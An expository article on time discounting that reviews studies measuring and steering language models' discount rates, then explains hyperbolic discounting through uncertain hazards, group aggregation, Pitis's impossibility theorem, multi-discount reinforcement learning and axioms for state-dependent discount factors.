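A language model is a program trained to continue text, and researchers measure its discounting by asking it the same kinds of questions. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. Each model answered 240 questions 20 times each, with the order of the options reversed half the time. The annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

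These rates are close to ordinary returns on savings and far below Thaler's, but the method covered only rates from 0 to 20 percent, so it could not have produced figures like his. Most models were consistent. On a scale where 1 means that a single interest rate explains every choice, 15 of the 16 scored at least 0.80. Giving the user one of 36 different names made almost no difference in the six models tested this way.

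In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked language models a standard set of 27 questions designed for people. Each question offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The models had a hyperbolic discount rate, k, below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a payment loses half its value after more than 200 days for a model and after about 77 days for a person.

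Other prompts produce much less patience. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) described a choice between money now and money later to the open model Qwen3-32B and asked for advice "in just a few words". Over delays from one hour to ten years, the later sum had to be on average 2.67 times the immediate sum before the model recommended waiting. In an exchange printed in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, and switched only when the earlier sum fell to 16 cents. This implies an annual rate of roughly 280 to 390 percent.

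That model's explanation of the switch included a reference to how humans value rewards and the term "hyperbolic discounting". Such explanations are weak evidence about how the model reached its answer, but they indicate that its training text probably included descriptions of these experiments. A human-looking curve may therefore imitate the literature.

### Which curve fits?

The best-known result on language models is from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), which offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the paper estimated the later sum at which the model was indifferent, then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to the results. The hyperbola closely matched the answers of GPT-4o (2024), but the exponential curve did not. The hyperbola also fitted better for models that scored higher on a general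 knowledge test.

The shape of the discount curve does not establish Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that larger models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.016, less than the 0.046 given by an exponential agent with γ = 0.95 per month. The researchers also excluded from the main analysis any model whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the trend with model size describes only the remaining models.

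A language model's answers could also fit a hyperbolic curve because it uses simple interest instead of compound interest. Under simple interest at a monthly rate k, $1,000 now is equivalent to $1,000 × (1 + kn) after n months, which is exactly the hyperbolic formula.

In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) report answers that make this kind of explanation plausible. They asked seven models, 100 times each, what sum in one year and what sum in ten years would be as good as $100 now. Half the models' typical answers for ten years were $259 or less, and $259 is what $100 becomes at 10 percent compound interest. The highest was $310, which matches 12 percent compound interest, and the lowest was $150, which matches 5 percent simple interest. The models may have been doing a finance exercise with a convenient interest rate.

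Erdem and Ashok used the two answers to calculate the quasi-hyperbolic β and δ. They report a δ above 1 for several models, which would mean that later rewards count for more, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. No model's median answer was above $110 for one year or below $150 for ten, and their formula gives a δ below 1 for every such pair. The middle answers, $105 and $259, give a δ of about 0.90 and a β of about 1.05, so the first year of delay matters slightly less than later years, which is the reverse of present bias. When they pooled the models with respondents from 53 countries, the middle answers were $200 and $1,000, which give a β of about 0.60.

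Some models have no clear discount curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether models wait more often when the delay is shorter or the extra payment for waiting is larger. Most did not, including several that reason at length before answering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that a small Qwen model became more biased towards the present when it wrote out its reasoning, while a larger one became more patient.

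### Do the answers carry over to action?

The evidence on this question is thin. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether language models could apply a time preference to a simple decision. The prompts offered $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and some set a deadline of one to five years, which only the first option could meet. About half the time, Qwen3-4B chose the option that would arrive too late, and its choice depended largely on the order in which the options appeared. Of the 29 other models tested, only leading commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a rule that failed with longer deadlines.

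Mráz and Shenk changed Qwen3-32B's time preference by altering its internal activity. They calculated the average difference between its activity on long-term answers and on short-term answers, and added this difference while the model was running. A strong shift towards the long term lowered the average premium for waiting from 2.67 times the immediate sum to 1.12 times, and an equal shift the other way raised it to 8.34 times. A random change of the same size had smaller effects, with no consistent direction.

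The same intervention affected the model's performance on 180 travel-planning tasks. A moderate push towards the long term helped its itineraries pass more common-sense checks, but a push towards the short term or a very strong push towards the long term made them worse. Planning a trip well is a different skill from giving up something now for something better later. The long-term training answers also tended to be more abstract, so they differed from the short-term ones in more than time.

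*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) tests models more directly by having them play a waiting game over many turns, though the paper cautions against treating them as substitutes for people. The studies that fitted discount rates or curves did not follow a model through a delay. A test like Halevy's would have a model choose between payments on days 30 and 31, let it work on a task until day 30, and then offer the choice again. If the model has no record of its first answer, its choice could change because of ordinary variation between answers, so the experimenter would also need to repeat the first question many times on the same date.

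## What happens when several exponential discount rates are combined?

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two exponential discount functions, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.5. Its own discount function is then

d(t) = 0.5 × 0.9^t + 0.5 × 0.5^t,

so d(1) = 0.70 and d(2) = 0.53. This function is not exponential, because an exponential function that falls from 1 to 0.70 in one step falls to 0.49 in the next. The mixture loses 30 percent of its value in the first step, 24 percent in the second and only about 10 percent in the eleventh.

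The same happens with any set of different discount factors that have positive weights. The ratio d(t+1)/d(t) is an average of the discount factors γ_i, weighted in proportion to w_i γ_i^t, where w_i is the original weight of γ_i. As t grows, the lower factors lose weight relative to the higher ones, so the ratio rises towards the highest factor.

The agent therefore reverses its preferences. It prefers 1 now to 1.37 one step later, which it values at 0.96. If both payments are one step further away, it values them at 0.70 and 0.73, so it plans to wait for the 1.37.

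### Keeping the weights or updating them

If the agent averages the two discount functions with equal weights again when the first payment becomes available, it takes the payment of 1 and abandons its plan. Fixed weights make its preferences time-invariant but time-inconsistent.

Alternatively, the agent can multiply each weight by its own discount factor after every step. The weights become 0.45 and 0.25, or 0.643 and 0.357 as shares of the total. The reward of 1.37 is now worth 1.37 × (0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5) ≈ 1.04, so the agent waits as planned. This rule divides all the weights on future rewards by the same number, 0.70, which is the condition for time consistency.

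| Steps elapsed | Share of γ = 0.9 | Share of γ = 0.5 | Value of 1 due at the next step | Later payment as good as 1 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.357 | 0.757 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.764 | 0.236 | 0.806 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.880 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.899 | 1.11 |

If the agent updates the weights, its patience depends on how much time has passed. Offered 1 immediately or 1.37 one step later, it takes the 1 at the start but waits for the 1.37 at every later date. The mixture is not stationary, so by Halevy's result no rule for the weights can make the agent both time-invariant and time-consistent.

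Whether the agent should update depends on what the two discount functions represent. They may represent two theories about the world, which experience can support or undermine, or the differing preferences of two people.

### An unknown risk of ending

Suppose an agent has no impatience, but its task has either a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of ending after each step, and the agent considers the two equally likely. A reward t steps away then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9^t + 0.5 × 0.5^t, as before. If the task survives the first step, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, raises the probability of the lower risk from 0.5 to 0.643. An agent that learns from the task's survival therefore updates the weights on the two exponentials automatically.

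Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applied this reasoning to a continuous range of possible risks. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−λt). Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that the probability density of λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Averaging the chance of survival over all possible hazards gives

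d(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. This is the hyperbolic discount function, even though every hazard the agent considers possible is constant.

Other beliefs about the hazard lead to other discount functions. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, an agent considers all hazards between 0 and k equally likely, and its discount function is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

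After surviving until time s, the agent multiplies the density of each λ by e^(−λs) and rescales. The result is again an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen from k to k/(1+ks). The weight on a reward after a further delay t is now

(1 + ks) / (1 + k(s + t)).

With k = 0.2 per day, the agent plans to wait for 110 on day 31 instead of taking 100 on day 30. By day 30, its estimate of the hazard has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.029 per day. It values the 110 at 110 × 7/7.2 ≈ 106.9, so it waits. The hyperbolic agent that abandoned this plan started again each day from k = 0.2 instead of lowering its estimate as it survived.

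Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves a more general result about a person who has a stock to consume and may die, or lose the stock, at any time. If the person updates by Bayes' rule and evaluates plans by their expected discounted utility, the person is time-consistent exactly when pure time preference, apart from the risk, is exponential. The risk can follow any pattern, because at date s the person divides every original survival probability by the probability of surviving to s, which leaves the proportions between dates unchanged.

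Such a person appears less impatient about distant delays if the hazard falls over time. Human mortality rises after childhood, so if the risk is death, the explanation needs a further assumption. Halevy supposes that people are born with different degrees of frailty and do not know their own. Each year they survive is evidence that they are robust, and if they learn fast enough, the hazard they expect falls even though ageing raises everyone's risk. The risk may also be that a promised payment never arrives, in which case the person may worry mostly about the first few weeks.

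Sozou's model explains why people asked on a single date give different answers about near and distant rewards, but not why they later change their minds. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, use the example of someone who plans in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 instead of eight hours on April 15, but then postpones it when April 1 comes. They argue that a person who updates as in Sozou's model would become even more determined not to postpone. The updated weights actually leave the ranking of the two plans unchanged, but the model does not predict the postponement in either case.

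Dasgupta and Maskin explain such reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen by day 10, while the blackberries are worth 15 and should ripen by day 20. Judged from the start, each crop has a 4 percent chance of ripening on any given day before its due date. Crows may also eat the fruit first, at a hazard rate of 0.1 per day. At the start, the blackberries are worth about 5.6 and the raspberries about 4.7. If neither crop has ripened just before day 10, the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries only about 8.2, because much of the blackberries' chance of ripening early has passed, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

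This reversal is consistent, because the bird has learned that the blackberries did not ripen early and would have planned to switch in that case. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals evolved an urge to switch that suits such conditions. In a laboratory where the delays are fixed, the same urge leads to the wrong choice, and some animals learn to commit themselves, as Rachlin and Green's pigeons did.

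### Groups with different discount rates

A government may not know which discount rate to use for the distant future. Martin Weitzman (1998) argued in "Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate" that it should average the discount factors, not the rates. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent a year, continuously compounded. A benefit of $1 million in 200 years is then worth about $67,700 today, almost all of it from the 1 percent case. At the average rate of 4 percent, it would be worth only about $335. A single rate of 1.35 percent would give the same value as the mixture over 200 years. Over longer periods, this equivalent rate falls toward 1 percent.

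In "Gamma Discounting" (2001), Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which discount rate they would use for climate policy. Their answers had a mean of about 4 percent and a standard deviation of about 3 percent. He fitted the answers with a gamma distribution, which includes Sozou's exponential distribution as a special case. With these figures, the discount rate implied by the average discount factor falls from 4 percent for the near future to about 1.2 percent after 100 years.

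Christian Gollier objected in 2004 that averaging future values instead of present values leads to the opposite conclusion. In the example with rates of 1 and 7 percent, a project that costs $1 today is worthwhile by Weitzman's method if it pays more than about $15 in 200 years. By Gollier's method, it would have to pay more than about $600,000, because that is how much $1 invested at the unknown rate would grow to on average. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in 2010 by accounting for how much an extra dollar is worth under each possible rate. Both methods then give the same answer, and if the rates are permanent, the long-run rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

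A falling discount rate is consistent if the government ties it to calendar dates or learns which rate is right. The survey does not let the government learn this over time, because the passing of ten years is not evidence against the economists who preferred 7 percent. If the government averages the same answers again each year, it will abandon some of its plans. Halevy likewise notes that a constant but unknown discount rate leads to inconsistent choices, whereas a constant but unknown risk of death does not.

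Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv studied groups whose members must share one stream of consumption. In "Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab" (2014), every member discounts exponentially, but at least two have different discount factors. Jackson and Yariv show that a planner who maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities must be present-biased. If the members value consumption in the same way apart from discounting, a short calculation shows why. Let the weights w_i add up to 1, so that d(0) = 1. Then

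d(2) − d(1)² = Σ w_i γ_i² − (Σ w_i γ_i)²,

which is the variance of the members' discount factors. Exponential discounting requires d(2) = d(1)², so the variance must be zero. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.53 − 0.49 = 0.04.

In a laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv asked participants to choose for groups of people with different discount factors. About three quarters of the participants were present-biased in these choices, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent. About a third chose as if adding up the members' utilities, while the others also seemed to care about how the benefits were distributed.

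In "Collective Dynamic Choice: The Necessity of Time Inconsistency" (2015), Jackson and Yariv extend the result beyond weighted sums. They conclude that a group must be time-inconsistent if its ranking respects every unanimous preference and no single member dictates it. They also show that voting can lead to circular preferences. Millner and Heal object that the conclusion about time inconsistency assumes time-invariance. A group can keep to its plans by updating the weights it gives its members, although its ranking is then neither stationary nor time-invariant.

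For a couple with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, updating would leave the impatient partner with only 5 percent of the influence after five steps. Judged from the first day, the impatient partner loses little, because they give a reward five steps away a weight of only 0.03. When that day comes, however, they care about it as much as anyone does, and may reasonably want the original agreement back.

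### Pitis's impossibility theorem

An agent with several objectives has the same problem as a group. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example of someone who can either work or play on each day. Playing earns 0.5 on an objective with γ = 0.5, and working earns 0.3 on another objective with γ = 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its values on the two objectives:

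- Playing every day is worth 1.00.
- Working every day is worth 3.00.
- Playing once and then always working is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20.
- Playing twice and then always working is worth 3.18.

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. If the agent recalculates each day with the same weights, it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

No Markov reward with a single discount factor makes playing exactly once the only best plan. The task has a single state, so a Markov reward function assigns a fixed reward to playing and a fixed reward to working. The best plan is then to always play or always work, unless the two rewards are equal and all plans are equally good.

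Pitis proves a general theorem from four assumptions about the objectives and the combined ranking:

- Each ranking satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so that the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its outcomes.
- Each ranking is time-consistent. Together with the first assumption, this gives a Bellman equation in which the discount factor may depend on the state and action.
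- If every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combined ranking. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value is then a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant.
- The method of combining works for any set of objectives, and every objective makes some difference to the result.

If there are also at least three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two, no combined ranking satisfies all four assumptions.

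The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. Suppose an agent with two objectives takes some action today and can then follow either of two policies. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the values of these policies tomorrow, as judged by each objective. If the agent discounts these differences separately and then adds them, the difference today is

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

If it first adds them and then applies a combined discount factor γ_c, the difference is

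γ_c(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

The two expressions must be equal for every pair of policies. Pitis constructs a pair with D₁ = 0 and D₂ ≠ 0. He takes three policies with different values under the first objective and mixes the best and worst at random, choosing the probabilities so that the mixture has the same value as the middle policy under that objective. For the mixture and the middle policy, the equation gives γ_c = γ₂. Another pair, with D₂ = 0, gives γ_c = γ₁. Both can be true only if the objectives have the same discount factor.

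The argument assumes that the weights are the same today and tomorrow. If they can depend on what has happened so far, the equations become w₁γ₁ = γ_c w₁′ and w₂γ₂ = γ_c w₂′, where w₁′ and w₂′ are tomorrow's weights. Multiplying each weight by its own discount factor solves them, as in the two-rate example. The equations determine only the ratio between the new weights, so γ_c can be chosen freely.

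With γ_c = 0.9 in the example of work and play, working still earns 0.3 every day. The combined reward for playing is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 each day, so it is 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. Playing is therefore better than working only on the first day. Because the combined reward depends on the date, it is not a Markov reward in the original task. It becomes one if the state also includes the current multiplier for each objective. This adds one number per objective, far less than recording the whole history.

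The theorem doesn't show that an agent ought to be time-consistent. Pitis points out that with consistent preferences, the first date decides what happens for ever, even though later generations may want something else. He proposes two compromises. The agent can restore the original weights after a fixed number of steps, or it can replace the multiplier at each step with

η × (old multiplier × γ_i/γ_c) + (1 − η) × (current generation's weight),

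where η is a number between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the first date stays in control, and with η = 0 each date decides for itself.

Pitis tests the second rule, which he calls historical discounting, on a version of the example in which tastes change over the first ten steps. The agent starts out wanting to play every day for its own sake and ends up valuing only one day of play in every ten. With η = 0, it plays for the first five steps and then every tenth step, which is worth 2.635 by its initial preferences. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105. The most it could achieve by its initial preferences is 3.200, so in this example letting later preferences take over with η = 0.9 loses about 3 percent of that value.

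### Learning with several discount factors

A program can calculate a hyperbolic value from exponential ones. The method of Fedus and colleagues uses the identity

1/(1 + kt) = ∫ γ^(kt) dγ,

where γ runs from 0 to 1. With k = 1, the area under the curve γ is 1/2, the area under γ² is 1/3, and so on. For a fixed policy, the value of the whole stream of rewards under hyperbolic discounting is therefore the average of its values under all these exponential discount functions, as long as the sums are finite. Each exponential value has its own Bellman equation, so the program can learn it with Q-learning, a standard method that improves its estimates of the value of each action from experience.

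The identity holds only if all the values refer to the same policy. In the factory example, the best policy with γ = 0.9 is always to run the machine gently, which is worth 100. The best policy with γ = 0.5 is always to run it hard, which is worth 22.4. These values average 61.2, but no single policy is worth more than about 60.6 under the equal mixture of the two discount functions.

The program has to use a finite set of discount factors. With ten equally spaced ones (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95) and k = 1, the average weight at delay 10 is 0.087, close to the correct 0.091. At delay 50 it is 0.008 instead of 0.020, because almost all of the average then comes from the 0.95 factor. Fedus and colleagues therefore put more of their discount factors near 1, but they set an upper limit because learning can become unstable as γ approaches 1.

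They first tested the method on a task called Pathworld, in which the agent makes a single choice between paths. Path i has i² steps and a reward of i at the end. During training there was no risk, and the agent discounted hyperbolically with k = 0.05. In the test there was no discounting, but the agent faced an unknown hazard, drawn at random with a mean of 0.05. The agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor.

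An agent with γ = 0.975 also chose the best path, so better estimates did not always lead to better choices. The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on roughly correct beliefs about the hazard. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the error was 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the agent with γ = 0.975.

The Atari experiments compared three versions of Rainbow, a strong program for learning to play video games. The original version learned values for a single discount factor. The second learned values for many discount factors and combined them to choose actions by hyperbolic discounting, and it scored higher than the original in 14 of 19 games, with three training runs per game. The third learned the same values as the second but chose actions using a single discount factor, and it did about as well as the second.

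The improvement therefore seems to have come from learning several values, not from hyperbolic choice. All the values share most of one neural network, so learning them together may help the network pick out useful features of the game. Hyperbolic discounting also had little opportunity to help, because Atari games do not draw a new hidden risk each time they are played. The extra learning did not always combine well with Rainbow's other features. In a separate test on ten games, Rainbow's method of choosing which past experiences to replay made the program with many discount factors perform worse in four.

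*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* lets the weights on the discount factors vary with the state. The program estimates a separate value for each of ten discount factors between 0.5 and 1. It trains a small network to set the weights so as to reduce the error in predicting the undiscounted total reward, and it chooses actions using the weighted average of the ten values.

Experiments with one discount factor at a time showed why different weights might be useful, because the best effective horizon differed between tasks. Horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best for collecting 40 rewards scattered over a grid, while horizons between 32 and 512 steps worked best for reaching a distant goal while avoiding lava. In a third task, which combined a large reward that disappeared after a time limit with several small ones, a horizon of 128 steps worked best.

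The adaptive program learned the three tasks one after another, with 4,000 attempts at each. Over ten training runs, its total reward usually stayed between 36 and the maximum of 40. In the third task it always learned to collect the large reward, worth 36, but was less reliable at collecting the small ones. Four runs settled on one of the three best discount factors for that task, while five put more weight on worse ones.

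The researchers helped the program adapt. Whenever the task changed, they reset its exploration rate and set a learning rate chosen for the new task, so it did not have to detect the change. The grids were also small enough for the program to store a separate value for every position, direction and action. The paper leaves larger tasks and a comparison with other adaptive methods to future work.

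## Can a fixed discount factor express every consistent preference?

An agent can keep to every plan it makes and still have preferences that no single discount factor fits. Pitis shows this with an agent that walks forever along the side of a cliff, which has three parallel paths. At each step it can stay on its path or jump down one level, but it cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns utilities to staying on each path forever and to four mixed routes.

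| Route | Assigned utility | Value implied by γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path, stay one step, then jump down | 70 | 70 |
| High path, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path, stay one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |

The last column assumes that the reward depends only on the agent's path and its action. The low path is worth 100, so the reward for each step there must be 10. Jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 in total, so the reward for the jump itself must be 80 − 0.9 × 100 = −10. In the same way, the reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 for a step on the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 for a step on the high path. Staying on the middle path forever is then worth −20, and staying on the high path forever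 is worth −30. Both values are wrong, and they incorrectly rank the middle path above the high one.

No other γ below 1 solves the problem. The reward must be 70 − 80γ for a step on the middle path and 60 − 70γ for a step on the high path. The middle path's reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, so the middle path always ranks above the high one. The error affects only inferior routes, because jumping down at once is still the best choice from either upper path.

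### Pitis's axioms

The cliff example would be harmless if the utilities in it were irrational, so Pitis sets out what he requires of a rational agent. The agent ranks prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy, and it covers everything that might happen if the agent follows the policy from there. Pitis assumes that the ranking does not depend on the date or on how the agent reached the state. The agent also ranks lotteries between prospects, and its ranking satisfies seven axioms:

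- **Asymmetry:** the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Negative transitivity:** if it does not prefer A to B, or B to C, it does not prefer A to C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the lottery is identical.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse.
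- **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions:** two policies are equally good in a state if they lead to the same course of events from there, even if they differ in situations that would never arise.
- **Dynamic consistency:** before taking an action, the agent prefers to follow it with policy Π instead of policy Ω exactly when it prefers Π to Ω after taking the action.
- **Horizon continuity:** if the agent follows Π for n steps and then switches to any other policy, the utility approaches that of Π as n grows.

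The first four axioms are the standard ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function U under which the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes. U is unique except for its zero and unit. Dynamic consistency applies to comparisons of policies made before the agent learns which state its action has led to, so Π can be better overall and still be worse than Ω in some of the possible next states.

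### Deriving the discount factor

For any state s and action a, there are two ways to measure how good a policy Π is for the steps after a. One is U(s,aΠ), the utility of taking a in s and then following Π. The other is E[U(s′,Π)], the expected utility of following Π from the next state s′, once the agent has taken a.

By dynamic consistency, both measures rank policies in the same order, and they also agree about lotteries between policies. Both are expected utilities, so they can differ only in their zero and unit. There must therefore be a number R(s,a) and a positive number Γ(s,a) such that, for every policy Π,

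U(s,aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a)E[U(s′,Π)].

This is a Bellman equation with a reward R and a discount factor Γ that may vary with the state and action.

The high path shows why the relation has to be a straight line. An agent there can jump at once (utility 70), stay one step before jumping (60) or never jump (50). The utility of staying one step is halfway between the other two, so the agent is indifferent between that option and an even chance of either of the others. To be consistent, the agent must remain indifferent if it first has to spend an extra step on the high path. The three utilities then become 60, 55 and 50, with the second still halfway between the others. Each new utility is 25 plus half the old one, so R = 25 and Γ = 0.5.

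Subtracting the equation for a policy Ω from the equation for Π removes the reward and leaves

Γ(s,a) = [U(s,aΠ) − U(s,aΩ)] / (E[U(s′,Π)] − E[U(s′,Ω)]).

A fixed γ therefore requires every transition to shrink differences in utility by the same ratio. The ratio is (60 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 0.5 on the high path and (70 − 0)/(80 − 0) = 0.875 on the middle path. Changing the zero or unit of utility would not affect either ratio.

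Pitis gives a set of rewards and discount factors that reproduces every utility in the table. A step on the high path earns 25 and has a factor of 0.5, while a step on the middle path earns 0 and has a factor of 0.875. The other three actions have a factor of 0.9. All these factors are below 1, so the distant future stops mattering and the example satisfies all seven axioms. Every Markov decision process with bounded rewards and a fixed γ below 1 also satisfies them, but the axioms do not imply a fixed γ. Koopmans derived a fixed γ by also requiring the first two dates to be separable from later ones, which Pitis does not require.

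A time-invariant hyperbolic agent violates dynamic consistency. In the gym example from Skalse and Abate, the agent initially values buying the membership and exercising 2 more than buying it and going home. After the purchase, it values exercising 1 less than going home. Γ for the purchase would therefore have to be 2/(−1) = −2, and a negative Γ reverses the ranking. In a task with a known end, where its discounted sums are finite, this agent satisfies the other six axioms because it still maximizes an expected value at each date.

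### Starting from histories

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach almost the same equation from preferences over trajectories, which are finite records of states and actions. They add one axiom, memorylessness, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Memorylessness requires that an agent who prefers one continuation to another still prefers it when the same earlier events come before both.

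Their theorem gives each transition t (here a transition, not a date) a reward r(t) and a positive "reward multiplier" m(t). If the trajectory h follows t, the utility is

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h).

For example, a course that gives a student −5 utility and doubles the utility of everything afterwards has r = −5 and m = 2. Taking the course first raises the value of a good career from 20 to 35, but lowers the value of a worse one from 4 to 3.

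The preferences determine m(t) uniquely unless every possible continuation after t is as good as stopping there. They also determine the rewards, up to a choice of unit. Pitis's Γ has a similar exception on the low path, where the agent has only one way to continue. That leaves no difference in utility from which to calculate a ratio, so a different factor with a suitable reward would work just as well.

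Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider a stronger axiom, additivity, which allows different opening events to replace each other even when they occur in only one branch of a lottery. It forces every multiplier to be 1. To see this, start with an even chance of a trajectory h or of nothing, which is as good as itself. Additivity allows t to come before h on one side of this comparison and before nothing on the other. The resulting equation is

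½[r(t) + m(t)u(h)] = ½r(t) + ½u(h),

so m(t) = 1 whenever u(h) is not zero. A fixed γ below 1 satisfies memorylessness but not additivity. To keep additive rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh would represent discounting as a chance that the task ends after each step.

### An axiom with the discount factor built in

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask when a reward can express a goal. The hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a ranking of lotteries between finite histories of observations and actions. They add an axiom called Temporal γ-Indifference to the four standard ones. For each transition t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries:

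- With probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), t happens and then history A. Otherwise B happens without t.
- With the same probability, t happens and then history B. Otherwise A happens without t.

If γ(t) = 1, each lottery has even chances, and the agent does not mind whether t delays A or B. If γ(t) = 0.5, t happens with probability 2/3 in each lottery. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and t earns 1. Then t followed by A is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and t followed by B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The first lottery gives either t followed by A, or B immediately, so it is worth (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 4 ≈ 5.33. The second gives either t followed by B, or A immediately, so it is worth (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 10 ≈ 5.33.

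In general, the indifference means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)],

which is Pitis's ratio test expressed as a preference. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, then u(t·B) is just the reward r(t), and the equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies the five axioms exactly when this equation represents it for some r and some γ(t) between 0 and 1.

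The ranking determines r up to a positive scale factor. It also determines γ, unless the agent is indifferent between all histories. In Pitis's version, the ranking determines the rewards less precisely, because the zero of utility is arbitrary. Adding a constant c to every utility adds c(1 − Γ(s,a)) to each reward, an amount that varies with Γ. The discount factors do not change.

Bowling and colleagues also show that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be above 1. The equivalence fails when γ(t) = 0, although they state it for that case too, because the agent is then indifferent between everything that might follow t, while memorylessness requires it to keep any preference it had.

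Neither theorem justifies the usual constant γ. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises this caveat about results of this kind. In Bowling and colleagues' account, even an ordinary game with γ = 0.99 has two discount factors, 0.99 during play and 0 on the final move. Unlike the variation in the cliff example, this variation is easy to avoid by adding a final state in which the agent stays forever and receives no reward.

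### Can a discount factor be above 1?

Pitis's axioms place no upper limit on the discount factor at any single step. Richard Meyer in 1976 and Larry Epstein in 1983 derived similar equations but concluded that the factor cannot be above 1. According to Pitis, they assumed that every trajectory has a utility and that these utilities are bounded.

Suppose an action has a discount factor of 1.2 and two trajectories differ in utility by 1. Putting the action in front of both trajectories raises the difference to 1.2. After 50 repetitions the difference is about 9,100, and it grows without limit. This is impossible if utilities are bounded, so the factor must be at most 1.

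Pitis replies that some of these trajectories could never happen. A chess player cannot make the same pawn move again and again, so there is no reason to require a preference about a game in which this happens. Similarly, if the student can take the course only once, its factor of 2 applies only once, and every possible trajectory can have a bounded utility.

He also rejects the assumption that each trajectory needs a utility of its own. In a second version of the cliff example, an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips down to the middle path half the time. Each attempt earns 25 and has a factor of 1.2. If the agent jumps to the low path after slipping, its utility satisfies

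U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80),

so U = 182.5. The discounted rewards from staying on the high path for ever would be infinite, but the chance of never slipping is zero. If the agent slipped on only 10 percent of steps, the future would get an average weight of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 per step on the high path, and trying to stay there would no longer have a finite utility.

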